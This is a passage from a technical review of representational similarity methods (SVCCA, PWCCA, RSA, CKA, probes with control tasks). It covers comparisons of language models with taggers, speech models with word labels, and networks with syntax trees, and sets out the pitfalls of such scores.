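The topic tagger's score below the shuffled baseline is harder to interpret than Saphra and Lopez allow. Learning topics favors keeping a slowly changing summary of the passage. A tagger trained on shuffled topics gains nothing from such a summary and may instead keep a more general record of recent words, which an LSTM also needs to predict the next word. The language model could then resemble the shuffled tagger more, even if it encoded topic well in a few directions. The low score therefore doesn't establish that the model had discarded the context needed to identify the topic. It also shows that shuffled taggers don't provide a true lower bound.

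### Why a high score may be wrong

The shuffled taggers show that two models can become similar just because they process the same text. A subtler problem is that properties of the text tend to occur together. In English, for example, a noun often follows "the". A language model and a tagger might both record that the last word was "the", which would help make their layers similar even if the language model had no general category of nouns. Klabunde and colleagues describe a related effect for CKA, which can overestimate similarity when features tend to occur together in the inputs.

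Shuffling the tags controls for only some of this. The shuffled taggers were between 5 and 22 percent accurate, which suggests that Saphra and Lopez shuffled the tags of individual tokens instead of giving each word one fixed random tag. A real part-of-speech tagger has to recognise words, as a language model does, and this alone could raise its similarity to the language model above the baseline's.

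Shared training data may raise the similarity scores. The coarse part-of-speech and topic taggers were trained on the 100 longest Wikipedia articles, which were also in the language model's training data. The comparison text seems to come from the same articles. The other three taggers were trained on a separate corpus, the Groningen Meaning Bank, so the coarse part-of-speech tagger had an advantage over them on Wikipedia text.

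Saphra and Lopez checked this by repeating the comparison on text from the Groningen collection. The scores of the taggers trained on that text were generally higher, but the curves had similar shapes, and they judged the differences too small to change their conclusions. The comparison between part of speech and topic is the best-supported part of the ranking because those two taggers used the same text.

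### Sixteen directions in a whole layer

A tagger with 17 tags can use at most 16 directions in its last layer to choose between them. It gives each tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all 17 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and 16 of these are independent. By the same reasoning, the fine part-of-speech tagger can use at most 35 directions and the topic tagger at most 99.

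The part-of-speech tag itself may need even fewer directions. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) searched for the fewest directions from which a probe could distinguish 45 parts of speech almost as well as it could from the full layer. They tested BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer, and ELMo, an LSTM-based language model with 1,024. In every layer, between 4 and 10 directions brought the probe within five percentage points of the best accuracy. When they gave each word an arbitrary tag instead, probes needed between 26 and 256 directions.

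SVCCA averages over many more directions than that if it keeps most of a layer. Suppose it keeps 200, and shared input alone would give each pair of directions a correlation of 0.3. If 16 of the pairs then match perfectly because both models represent part of speech, the score becomes

(16 × 1 + 184 × 0.3) / 200 = 0.36

Perfect agreement about part of speech raises the score by only 0.06. A slight improvement in all the other directions could raise it by the same amount. But if the cut leaves only 20 directions, the same 16 matches raise the score from 0.3 to 0.86.

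How much of the similarity concerns part of speech depends on how the tagger uses its layer. Training might concentrate nearly all the layer's variance in directions that separate the tags, in which case the average correlation would mostly reflect part of speech. But a recurrent tagger also has to store information about earlier words to predict later tags, and that information takes up other directions. Saphra and Lopez treat the number of canonical directions as an adjustable setting and don't give its value, so readers can't tell from the published scores how much of the similarity concerns the tags.

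One could check which matched patterns separate nouns from verbs, as Raghu did for classes of images, and then test whether removing those patterns lowers the similarity score.

### The case against probes and the reply

Saphra and Lopez object to probes for reasons besides the flat curves. Earlier work found that with enough training examples, probes often did better on random word embeddings than on the layers of a trained model. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can memorize each word's tag without using any grammatical information from the model.

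Saphra explains that random vectors can make it easier for a probe to give related words different tags, because they keep all words well apart. A trained model places related words such as "philosophy" and "philosophical" close together.

Another objection to probing is that a model may contain information it doesn't use. In one study of machine translation, probes could often predict the right tense from a model's activations even when its translation had the wrong tense. Similarity to a tagger doesn't show that a model uses the information either. Saphra says nobody had yet shown whether language models that are more similar to taggers perform better, and calls this an essential test of whether similarity analysis avoids the problem.

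A probe's results also depend on its design. If a simple probe finds part of speech in a recurrent layer but not in the embedding layer, the tag might depend on context, or the embedding might contain the tag in a form that only a recurrent layer can decode. Saphra and Lopez avoid this ambiguity by comparing layers of the same type, embedding with embedding and recurrent with recurrent.

Like a linear probe, CCA fits weights to the language model's activations, but it fits them to match patterns in the tagger's layer instead of the tags. If the tagger's layer contained only its scores for the tags, CCA would work much like a set of linear probes.

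The main defence of probes is to measure how much they can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured selectivity on both recurrent layers of ELMo and on an untrained recurrent layer applied to ELMo's word embeddings.

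| Layer | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Nonlinear probe: accuracy | Nonlinear probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The three layers differ clearly in selectivity but hardly at all in accuracy. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate on the untrained layer than on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer has learned almost nothing. Selectivity is highest for the second layer, where probes seem to rely least on recognising individual words.

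The nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as easily as real ones, scoring 92.8 percent on the control task for ELMo's first layer. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Saphra and Lopez's probe also had a nonlinear step, so their flat curves may reflect the weakness of a powerful probe without a control rather than of probing in general.

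Control tasks have limits too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the layer preserves the identity of words, as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. Another control compares the probe's results on the real representations with its results on randomised ones. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) tested both controls on parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, and found that they mostly agreed about which probes were better.

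Controls are now standard practice. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still presents selectivity as the way to judge whether a probe's accuracy reflects the layer. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the layer lacks a property, because it shows only that this kind of probe could not extract it. The same caution applies to a low SVCCA score between a layer and a tagger.

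On present evidence, a linear probe with a control is better for testing whether a layer contains part-of-speech information. It measures the property directly and identifies directions that researchers can alter. Hernandez and Andreas altered such directions in BERT's last layer, which impaired the model's ability to make nouns and verbs agree. The tagger comparison takes less computation for testing many saved versions of a model, and it detects changes that don't show up in accuracy, but it doesn't identify what has changed.

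Researchers could apply the same control to similarity scores by training a second tagger to predict the next word's fixed random tag. If the language model resembled this tagger as closely as it resembled the part-of-speech tagger, the high score for part of speech would show only that both models had learned to predict words.

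## What other simple tasks or descriptions can serve as the reference?

Besides a tagger, the reference can be a network trained on another task or a written description that involves no network, such as a list of word labels or a set of syntax trees.

### Networks trained on other visual tasks

Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, used RSA to compare networks that each perform one visual task. The networks came from Taskonomy, an earlier project with over four million labelled indoor photographs. Its tasks include classifying objects, locating vanishing points and removing noise. Each network uses the same encoder design to compress the photograph, then a decoder to turn the result into an answer. Dwivedi and Roig ran 500 photographs through 20 of the networks, built an RDM from each encoder's output using correlation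 distance, and compared the RDMs with Spearman correlation.

The tasks fell into groups concerning the flat image, three-dimensional shape, and the meaning of the picture's contents. Nearly all the networks were alike in the encoder's first block, whatever their task, and the groups emerged only in deeper layers.

Because the encoders share a design and the photographs are the same, any differences must come from the tasks or from chance differences between training runs. Dwivedi and Roig also trained much smaller networks on about 10,000 photographs from a single building, then ranked the tasks by their similarity to each small network. On average, these rankings correlated at 0.84 with those from the full-size networks, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. It also means that a reference model can be small and take little compute to train.

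The practical aim was to choose a network to fine-tune for a new task without having to fine-tune and compare every candidate. The network that RSA ranked as most similar was the best starting point for 7 of 17 tasks, among the best three for 14, and among the best five for 16. Picking at random from the 16 candidates for each task would give about 1, 3 and 5.

Dwivedi and Roig then tried a task from outside Taskonomy, labelling every pixel in the Pascal VOC photographs by the kind of object it belongs to. They trained a small network on this task and used it as the reference. The table lists some of the Taskonomy networks from most to least similar to the reference. The last column shows how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones after fine-tuning.

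| Original task of the starting network | Overlap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Classifying objects | 64.9% |
| Classifying scenes | 65.3% |
| Finding edges where one object hides another | 65.0% |
| Labelling pixels in indoor photographs | 64.9% |
| Reproducing the input | 59.0% |
| Finding vanishing points | 58.9% |
| None (random weights) | 60.8% |

Dwivedi and Roig stress that the network already trained to label pixels was not the best choice. But the top four results are within half a percentage point, which is too close to rank them without repeated runs. The similarity score did separate the networks that helped from those that did worse than random weights.

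Similarity doesn't always predict transfer. *Reverse Probing* (2025) used representations from BERT models tuned on other tasks to train a system for coreference resolution, working out which expressions refer to the same thing. The question-answering and name-recognition models were both very different from a model trained on coreference, but the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 50.8 with the question-answering model and 35.6 with the name-recognition model. The comparison used cosine similarity between the models' activations, which pairs neurons by position, so RSA might have given a different result.

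### One network, three training objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured how much the training objective alone changes a network's layers in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained transformers of the same design to translate English, to predict the next word, and to recover words hidden from a sentence (masked language modelling, which is how BERT learns). All three models started from the same weights and used the same English sentences, 5.8 million in the main experiment.

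They compared corresponding layers with PWCCA over more than 100,000 tokens. With that many tokens and 512 neurons per layer, the plain mean correlation between unrelated layers would be only about 0.06. Models with different objectives differed far more than models that shared an objective but had different starting weights. The translation and masked models were closer to each other than either was to the next-word model.

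Voita and colleagues suggest two reasons. The translation and masked models have access to the whole sentence, while the next-word model has only the words so far. The first two also have to preserve information about the current word, whereas the next-word model has to predict the next word. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because next-word prediction changes both the context and the target. Saphra and Lopez's results with left-to-right taggers suggest that the target matters on its own, since the coarse part-of-speech tagger's score depended heavily on which word it labelled.

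PWCCA measures how much the models differ but doesn't identify the differences. To identify them, Voita and colleagues collected 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and checked whether the nearest representations belonged to the same word. In the next-word model, information about the current word decreased from the bottom layer to the top. In the masked model, it decreased and then increased again near the top, where the model predicts that word.

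Voita and colleagues also used PWCCA to compare a model with an altered copy of itself. They stopped the other tokens in a sentence from attending to one chosen token at one layer, then measured how much the other tokens' representations changed. Rare words had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation model and throughout the next-word model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. Masked training hides or replaces some words, which might discourage a model from relying on any single one. They tested this by randomly replacing 10 percent of the input words while training the other two models, and the extreme influence disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score between two finished models, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

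*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) continues training an encoder, a model that reads text in both directions, by predicting either the next word or masked words. It measures the changes with CKA and uses the difference between runs with different random seeds as a baseline. Both objectives greatly change the middle and deep layers, but only next-word prediction greatly changes layers 0 to 7.

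*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage from noise instead of writing it token by token. Models trained this way from the start have many redundant early layers and a weaker bias towards recent tokens. Published models usually differ in training data as well as objective, so it is less certain that the objective explains these results than it is in Voita and colleagues' controlled experiment.

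### Labels for sounds and words

Speech models are convenient for testing written references because software can align a recording with its transcript and label every sound and word. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, studied wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings by picking out the true content of a hidden stretch from decoys. They used CCA to compare the model's layers with standard acoustic features, with vectors that reflect how words sound, and with GloVe word vectors, which are learned from text. For labels of phones (individual speech sounds) and words, they used mutual information instead.

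Acoustic features were clearest in the layers near the bottom. Phones, words and word meaning were clearest further up, in roughly that order. The layers above these became more like the input again.

In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) extended the work to 11 models and applied PWCCA directly to the labels. They turned each label into a one-hot vector. For a vocabulary of 500 words, this is a row of 500 numbers, with a 1 in the column for the spoken word and 0 everywhere else. The rows form a table that replaces the second layer's activation matrix.

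CCA then finds the weighted sums of neurons that best separate the words. For each sum, ρ² is the share of its variance that comes from differences between words rather than between recordings of the same word. The method is therefore close to a linear probe. Its results also differ from those of RSA with the same labels. If the labels are "animal" and "vehicle", CCA gives the small layers A, B and C each a score of 1, because all three contain pattern a. With RSA, the same distinction fitted A and B but not C, where pattern a is weak.

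In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023), Pasad, Chien and colleagues found that speech models with similar CCA scores for word identity varied widely on a test that used the cosine distance between two recordings to decide whether they contained the same word. All the models contained information about word identity, but in some it had less influence on the distances.

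With so many labels, overfitting is a risk. In 2022, Pasad and colleagues fitted CCA on 80% of about 7,000 recorded words. With that many examples, a layer of 768 neurons would reach a mean squared correlation of about 0.14 with unrelated labels. They therefore calculated the score on a separate 10% of the words. They had not split the data in 2021, but the trends were similar with and without the split. They also tested networks with random weights, whose representations changed little from layer to layer, so the trends in the trained models came from training.

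Phone and word information peaked in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 and in higher layers of HuBERT. HuBERT learns to predict cluster labels for hidden stretches of speech. It trains in rounds, and after the first round those labels come from one of its own earlier layers. Pasad and colleagues linked the difference between the models to their training objectives, although they noted that HuBERT's phone information had peaked in lower layers after the first round. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) compares layers using phone, word and speaker labels and attributes the difference to the repeated rounds. Such comparisons can show where each model holds the information, but not why two models differ when their training differs in several ways.

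The scores can save work when choosing a layer to build on. Across ten combinations of model and task, a layer's CCA score for words had a mean rank correlation of 0.90 with the layer's performance on the task. The correlation was only 0.66 for the weights that a system learned when it could use all the layers. However, two of the top layers of a large wav2vec 2.0 model failed to train for speech recognition at all, despite a phone score of 0.6.

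For grammar, the 2023 study described each word with 45 numbers, which give how often the word has each part-of-speech tag in an annotated corpus. "Light", for example, gets 0.52 for noun, 0.41 for adjective and small values for proper noun and verb. A similar set of 41 numbers describes meaning. In the smaller models, the same middle layers matched both descriptions best, while the match with pronunciation peaked in lower layers.

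"Light" has the same vector in "a light bag" as in "turn on the light", so a layer could score well by recognising words without working out their grammatical role. Hewitt and Liang's control task addresses this problem for probes. The equivalent here would be to give each word a random vector and see how high the layer scores against those vectors.

### Distances between syntax trees

Syntax trees, which show how the words of a sentence group into phrases, can serve as the reference in RSA. They are hard to represent as rows of numbers, but RSA needs only a distance between each pair of trees. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) derived this distance from a tree kernel, which measures how many fragments two trees share.

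Take the noun phrase "the apple". It splits into a determiner and a noun, which lead to "the" and "apple". A fragment is any connected part of the tree that includes every branch of each split it uses. This tree has six:

- the determiner with "the"
- the noun with "apple"
- the split into determiner and noun, with no words
- the split with "the" filled in
- the split with "apple" filled in
- the whole tree

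"The pear" also has six fragments and shares three of them. The similarity is 3/√(6 × 6) = 0.5, so the distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Long sentences have too many fragments to list, so the calculation compares every node m in one tree with every node n in the other:

C(m, n) = 0 if the nodes have different labels or split differently

C(m, n) = λ if both have the same label and lead directly to the same word

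C(m, n) = λ × (1 + C(m₁, n₁)) × (1 + C(m₂, n₂)) × … otherwise

Here m₁ and n₁ are the nodes' first branches, m₂ and n₂ their second, and so on. The kernel is the sum of C over all pairs of nodes. With λ = 1 every fragment counts equally, while lower values give large fragments less weight. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the similarity of "the apple" and "the pear" from 0.5 to 0.59.

Chrupała and Alishahi first tried the method on networks whose task they knew exactly. They trained LSTMs to read sums such as ((6+2)−(3+7)) and produce the final digit of the answer, the depth of the tree, or the same sum with each operator moved to the front. The last task requires the most information about the tree. The table gives RSA scores with three references, using λ = 0.5 for the trees, and the score of a linear probe for depth.

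| Network | RSA: answer | RSA: depth | RSA: tree | Probe: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Trained to give the answer | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Trained to give the depth | 0.01 | 0.72 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained to move the operators | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Each reference scored highest with the network whose task most required it. The untrained network scored −0.33 with the trees, so zero isn't always the right baseline. Training on the operator task raised that score by 0.86, to 0.53. The probe also predicted depth well from the untrained network, although depth had little effect on that network's distances.

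For English, they used 2,002 sentences with hand-checked trees and replaced every word in the trees with the same placeholder, so that only structure counted. With λ = 0.5, the best layer of a 24-layer BERT scored 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the best layer of an untrained copy. InferSent, a sentence encoder based on an LSTM, scored 0.30 after training and 0.24 before, so most of its score did not come from training. Simple word counts scored 0.18, perhaps because words such as "because" and "which" tend to occur in particular structures.

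Setting λ = 1 makes the test stricter. The score for word counts fell to −0.01 and the score for BERT's best layer fell to 0.18, but the trained models still did better than their untrained copies. In both versions, BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22 and then declined.

Chrupała and Alishahi also used a measure closer to a probe. They described each sentence by its similarity to 200 other sentences, once using the network and once using the trees, and trained a linear regression to predict the tree-based similarities from the network-based ones. For λ = 0.5, BERT's best layer scored 0.70 and its untrained copy scored 0.53. The regression can detect information about trees even when other properties dominate the distances, but it also recovers a good deal of that information from word counts, which scored 0.50.

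### Written descriptions during training

A written description doesn't change, so researchers can compare it with a model at any stage of training. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, did this for the context-free word embeddings in 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. Their hypothesis RDMs grouped words by part of speech, by dictionary tags such as "transitive" or "informal", and by classes of verbs that behave alike. They also used people's ratings of how similar two words are.

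In Pythia, the correlation with one set of ratings settled within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Correlations with the three grammatical groupings peaked around 15 percent of the way through training and then fell slightly. In OLMo, the correlation with part of speech rose sharply at a similar point, then kept rising instead of falling. Both results fit Saphra and Lopez's conclusion that language models learn about part of speech early, although the embeddings can't show how a model works out a word's role in a sentence.

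Papadimitriou and Prince warn against treating the scores as measures of how strongly a model encodes grammar, because a very high correlation with the part-of-speech RDM would mean that the embeddings contained almost nothing else. They recommend comparing scores between hypotheses or between stages of training. They also include a baseline with random groups that match the verb classes in number and size.

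That baseline doesn't control for how common the words are. Words like "the" and "of" are very common and grammatically distinctive, and the embeddings increasingly grouped words of similar frequency during training. Some of the part-of-speech score may therefore come from frequency, and Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. Drawing each random group from words of matching frequency would be a fairer test.

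Competing descriptions can also overlap. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages whose structure they had designed. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs has one of two colours and one of four shapes, and the model must give one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The training signal does not indicate that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

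They compared the last layer with two tables of similarities. One lists how many attributes each pair of inputs shares, and the other records only whether the pair has the same label. Early in training, the last layer of some models had a correlation close to 1 with the attribute table. Later this correlation fell and the correlation with the label table rose. These models first grouped inputs by colour and shape, without any instruction to do so, and then moved towards keeping all eight labels equally far apart.

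In both tables, inputs with the same label are the most similar. If the eight labels are equally common, the correlation between the tables is 0.71, so a model that represented only the labels would appear to fit the attributes well. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by leaving out all pairs with the same label, and the early grouping by attributes remained.

The same study shows how hard it is to completely describe a real language. Even in the most complex of its artificial languages, every word has the same part of speech, so words are categorized only by meaning. Zhao and colleagues note that if a model also had to learn grammar, there would be no single correct table to compare it with.

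### Trained models or written descriptions?

A high score with a written description is easier to interpret than one with a trained reference model, because the description contains only what its author put into it. A trained model may also represent things unrelated to the property of interest. Similarly, Pasad and colleagues rejected GloVe and BERT vectors as references in their 2023 study because the vectors mix grammar and meaning, so a high score would not show which of the two a speech model had learned.

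A written description leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. For example, the part-of-speech RDM puts every noun at the same distance from every verb and every adverb, while a tagger can learn that some classes behave more alike than others.

Dwivedi and Roig compared the two kinds of reference directly by repeating their analysis with the correct answers for each photograph in place of the networks' activations. The tasks then grouped by the format of their answers instead of by type. Two tasks can require the same visual features even if their answers look nothing alike, and this similarity appeared only in the trained networks' activations.

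Changing something known and measuring how the score changes can make either kind of reference more informative. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with two written descriptions, one grouping pictures by shape and the other by colour. When the prompt asks about colour instead of shape, the fit with colour rises and the fit with shape falls. Shape fits better under both prompts, so a comparison under only one prompt would not have shown the effect of the question.

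With a trained reference, researchers can change the text. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They first calculated the ordinary RSA score between two models on the same sentences. Then they altered one property of the sentences, such as who did what to whom, and replaced the second model's distances with

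Dᵢⱼ = d( f(xᵢ), f(g(xⱼ)) )

Here f gives the second model's activations, xᵢ is an original sentence and g(xⱼ) is an altered one. The first model receives only original sentences. A large drop in the correlation suggests that the altered property contributes to the agreement between the models.

Changing the logical scope of a sentence (which part a word like "not" or "every" applies to) reduced the agreement most. Changing sentence structure, the roles in an event or the order of ideas had much smaller effects. But only the second model processes the altered sentences, so the drop depends on how far their representations move in that model. Agreement could fall sharply even if the first model did not represent scope at all.

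Wu and Khosla also compared the models on sentences that shared one property. The average RSA score was 0.48 on a varied set of sentences and 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning, but 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical structure. Differences in structure may therefore account for some of the models' agreement on ordinary text. This approach doesn't need a tagger or a written table of distances, but researchers still have to choose which property to hold constant.

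## Can two models look alike and compute different things?

Experiments on networks whose tasks are fully known show that two networks can get a high similarity score while relying on different features of the input, and that two networks that compute the same functions can get a low one. Comparisons between a language model and a tagger depend on the assumption that layers with similar representations do similar work, which these experiments show can be false.

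### Simple features take up most of the variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report several features of an input at once, then measured how much of a layer's activity each feature accounted for. In the basic experiment, each input was a row of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was simply the value of one of them. The hard feature depended on four others:

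hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

This is 1 if an odd number of the four are 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining inputs were noise. The two features were independent, and each had its own output. The network learned to compute both perfectly, even for inputs that were not in the training data.

Lampinen and colleagues measured the last hidden layer, where both features have the same role because each output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. They used linear regression to predict the activations from a feature's value, and took the share of variance explained as the feature's strength. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent.

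The network still depends on the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues showed this by calculating how the activations differ between inputs with and without the feature, then adding or subtracting multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answer about the hard feature for every input without changing its answers about the easy feature, unless the change was extremely large. The same procedure worked for the easy feature but needed a bigger change.

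Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. The other cause is that a layer can represent a hard feature in many ways, for example by recording how many of the four inputs are 1. The researchers therefore repeated the regression with a separate label for every combination of the four inputs. This closed the gap in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but not in those that had learned both features together.

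A feature present in 10 percent of the training examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to explain more variance.

The bias doesn't always favour the simplest feature. Residual networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. Small networks trained to convergence with Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. All these networks were small and trained on artificial data, so the size of the bias in a large language model is unknown.

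### What the imbalance does to RSA

A short calculation shows why RSA can almost miss the hard feature. Suppose the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one and the layer represents nothing else. The squared distance between two inputs is then proportional to

D = 10E + H

where E is 1 if the inputs differ in the easy feature and 0 if they don't, and H does the same for the hard feature. If each feature divides the inputs evenly, E and H are uncorrelated and vary equally. The Pearson correlation of D with the distances in a network that represents only the easy feature is 10/√101, or 0.995. With a network that represents only the hard feature, it is 1/√101, or 0.10. The first network performs both tasks perfectly, but RSA makes it look like a copy of the easy-task network.

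Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of distortion when they trained networks on different pairs of features, with five seeds for each pair, and compared the networks using Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums were less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only simple linear features. Cosine distance gave similar results.

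Unequal variance within one network cannot fully explain that result, because two networks with the same imbalance should still resemble each other. The networks must also represent the hard features differently.

### Two ways to compute the same function

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) illustrates this with XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it in at least two ways. In network P, one neuron responds if both inputs are 1 and the other if at least one is, and the output subtracts the first neuron's response from the second's. In network Q, one neuron responds if only the first input is 1 and the other if only the second is, and the output adds their responses.

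| Inputs | P: both | P: at least one | Q: second only | Q: first only | Output of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network P gives identical activations to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and places (0, 0) and (1, 1) farthest apart. Network Q does the reverse. The other four distances are 1 in both networks, so the Pearson correlation between their RDMs is −0.79, even though the networks give the same output for every input. CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0. The correlation of 1 corresponds to XOR itself, which each network must be able to produce as a weighted sum of its activations.

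Large networks probably contain some neurons of both kinds, which would explain why the scores between real networks trained on XOR are usually positive. But a network can still rely more on one solution than the other. Such differences are more limited for a simple linear feature, because its natural representations are all linear transformations of one another.

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar effect in image classifiers. They made pictures that each combined one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, then trained the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these features. Pairs of networks trained on shape had an average RSA score of 0.624, compared with 0.408 for pairs trained on texture, which was the hardest of the three features to read from an untrained network. Pairs of untrained networks scored 0.619, so training on texture made networks less alike.

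Networks trained on different features were even less similar, and each resembled an untrained network more than a network trained on another feature. RSA therefore detected the difference between tasks. But within-task similarity scores vary so much across tasks that a ceiling measured on one task cannot be used for another.

Even when the ceiling is the similarity score between two seeds trained on the right task, a model that can't do the task can exceed it. In the 2025 follow-up, networks trained on several easy features scored as more similar to networks trained on several hard ones than the hard-task networks did to each other.

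### What this means for simple-task references

A reference model trained on a simple task tends to get higher RSA and CKA scores, because the feature it represents is likely to be strong in the complex model it is compared with. A high score shows that the two models share that feature, but not that the complex model does little else. In the calculation above, the easy-task reference scores 0.995 against a network that also performs a second, equally important task.

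By contrast, a reference trained on a hard task can score close to zero with a model that performs the task perfectly, because the feature has little variance in the model or because the reference and the model represent it differently. A ranking of properties by score therefore partly reflects how simple they are and how early the model learned them.

This matters for the finding that a language model resembles a part-of-speech tagger more than a topic tagger. Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA, which gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, so unequal variance should affect their scores less than it would affect RSA. A cut at 99 percent of the variance would also keep most of a feature that accounts for 5 percent, though a much stricter cut might not. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network's layer, the network's accuracy was perfect on the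 easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

Differences in how models represent a property can lower an SVCCA score as well, which may be another reason for the low topic score.

In the small networks, the variance of the easy feature kept rising long after the networks had mastered it. So when a similarity measure depends on variance, rising similarity to a simple-task reference during training doesn't show that the model is still learning the task.

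### Different features, same distances

Two networks can also score as highly similar without using the same feature, if their features vary together across the test inputs. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that represents objects' shininess and another that represents their shape. Light bulbs resemble balloons in both shininess and shape and differ from dogs in both, so the two systems produce similar RDMs on a set of such objects.

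They tested an extreme case on CIFAR-10. One network learned to classify ordinary photographs. Others learned from the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position gave away the class. To choose the positions, the researchers:

1. measured how far apart the ordinary network placed the ten classes;
2. searched for ten pixel positions whose distances from one another had a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with those measurements;
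3. made two further sets of positions, one unrelated to the measurements and one negatively correlated with them.

The networks trained with the added pixel classified photographs perfectly when it was present and at about chance when it was absent, so they had learned almost nothing useful about the objects. But on photographs with the pixel, RSA rated the network trained on the matching positions about as similar to the ordinary network as two ordinary networks were to each other.

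The networks trained on the other two sets of positions scored much lower, although they also classified the marked photographs perfectly. The high score therefore came from the arrangement of the pixels, not just from sorting the photographs into the same ten classes.

The same method worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues took 3,200 images that other researchers had shown to macaques and marked each category with a small white patch. They positioned the patches so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the animals' inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the brain data as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmarked images.

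These experiments show that the problem is possible, but the researchers deliberately fitted the pixel positions to the target. Their last experiment is more relevant to ordinary data because they placed the pixels according to the categories alone, with all the animate categories close together and faces closer to one another than to bodies. The resulting networks matched recordings from the human brain as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained on random positions scored significantly lower.

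Natural features such as colour and texture may follow the same hierarchy, since a dog looks more like a cat than like a ship in many ways. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found such a confound in any published comparison.

Using more inputs of the same kind or a shuffled baseline would not reveal the added pixel. Correcting for the similarity of the raw images would not help much either, since one pixel hardly changes how similar two photographs are.

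### Same information, different distances

Symmetries in the inputs can produce the opposite error. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with four neurons that represent a compass direction and have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

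Subtracting the activations of two opposite neurons gives one coordinate of the input, and the other pair gives the second. The next layer can therefore recover the direction exactly, wherever the four preferred directions point. Turning all four by an angle φ loses nothing, but it changes the dot product between the responses to two inputs at right angles, such as north and east:

north · east = sin φ cos φ, for φ from 0 to 90 degrees

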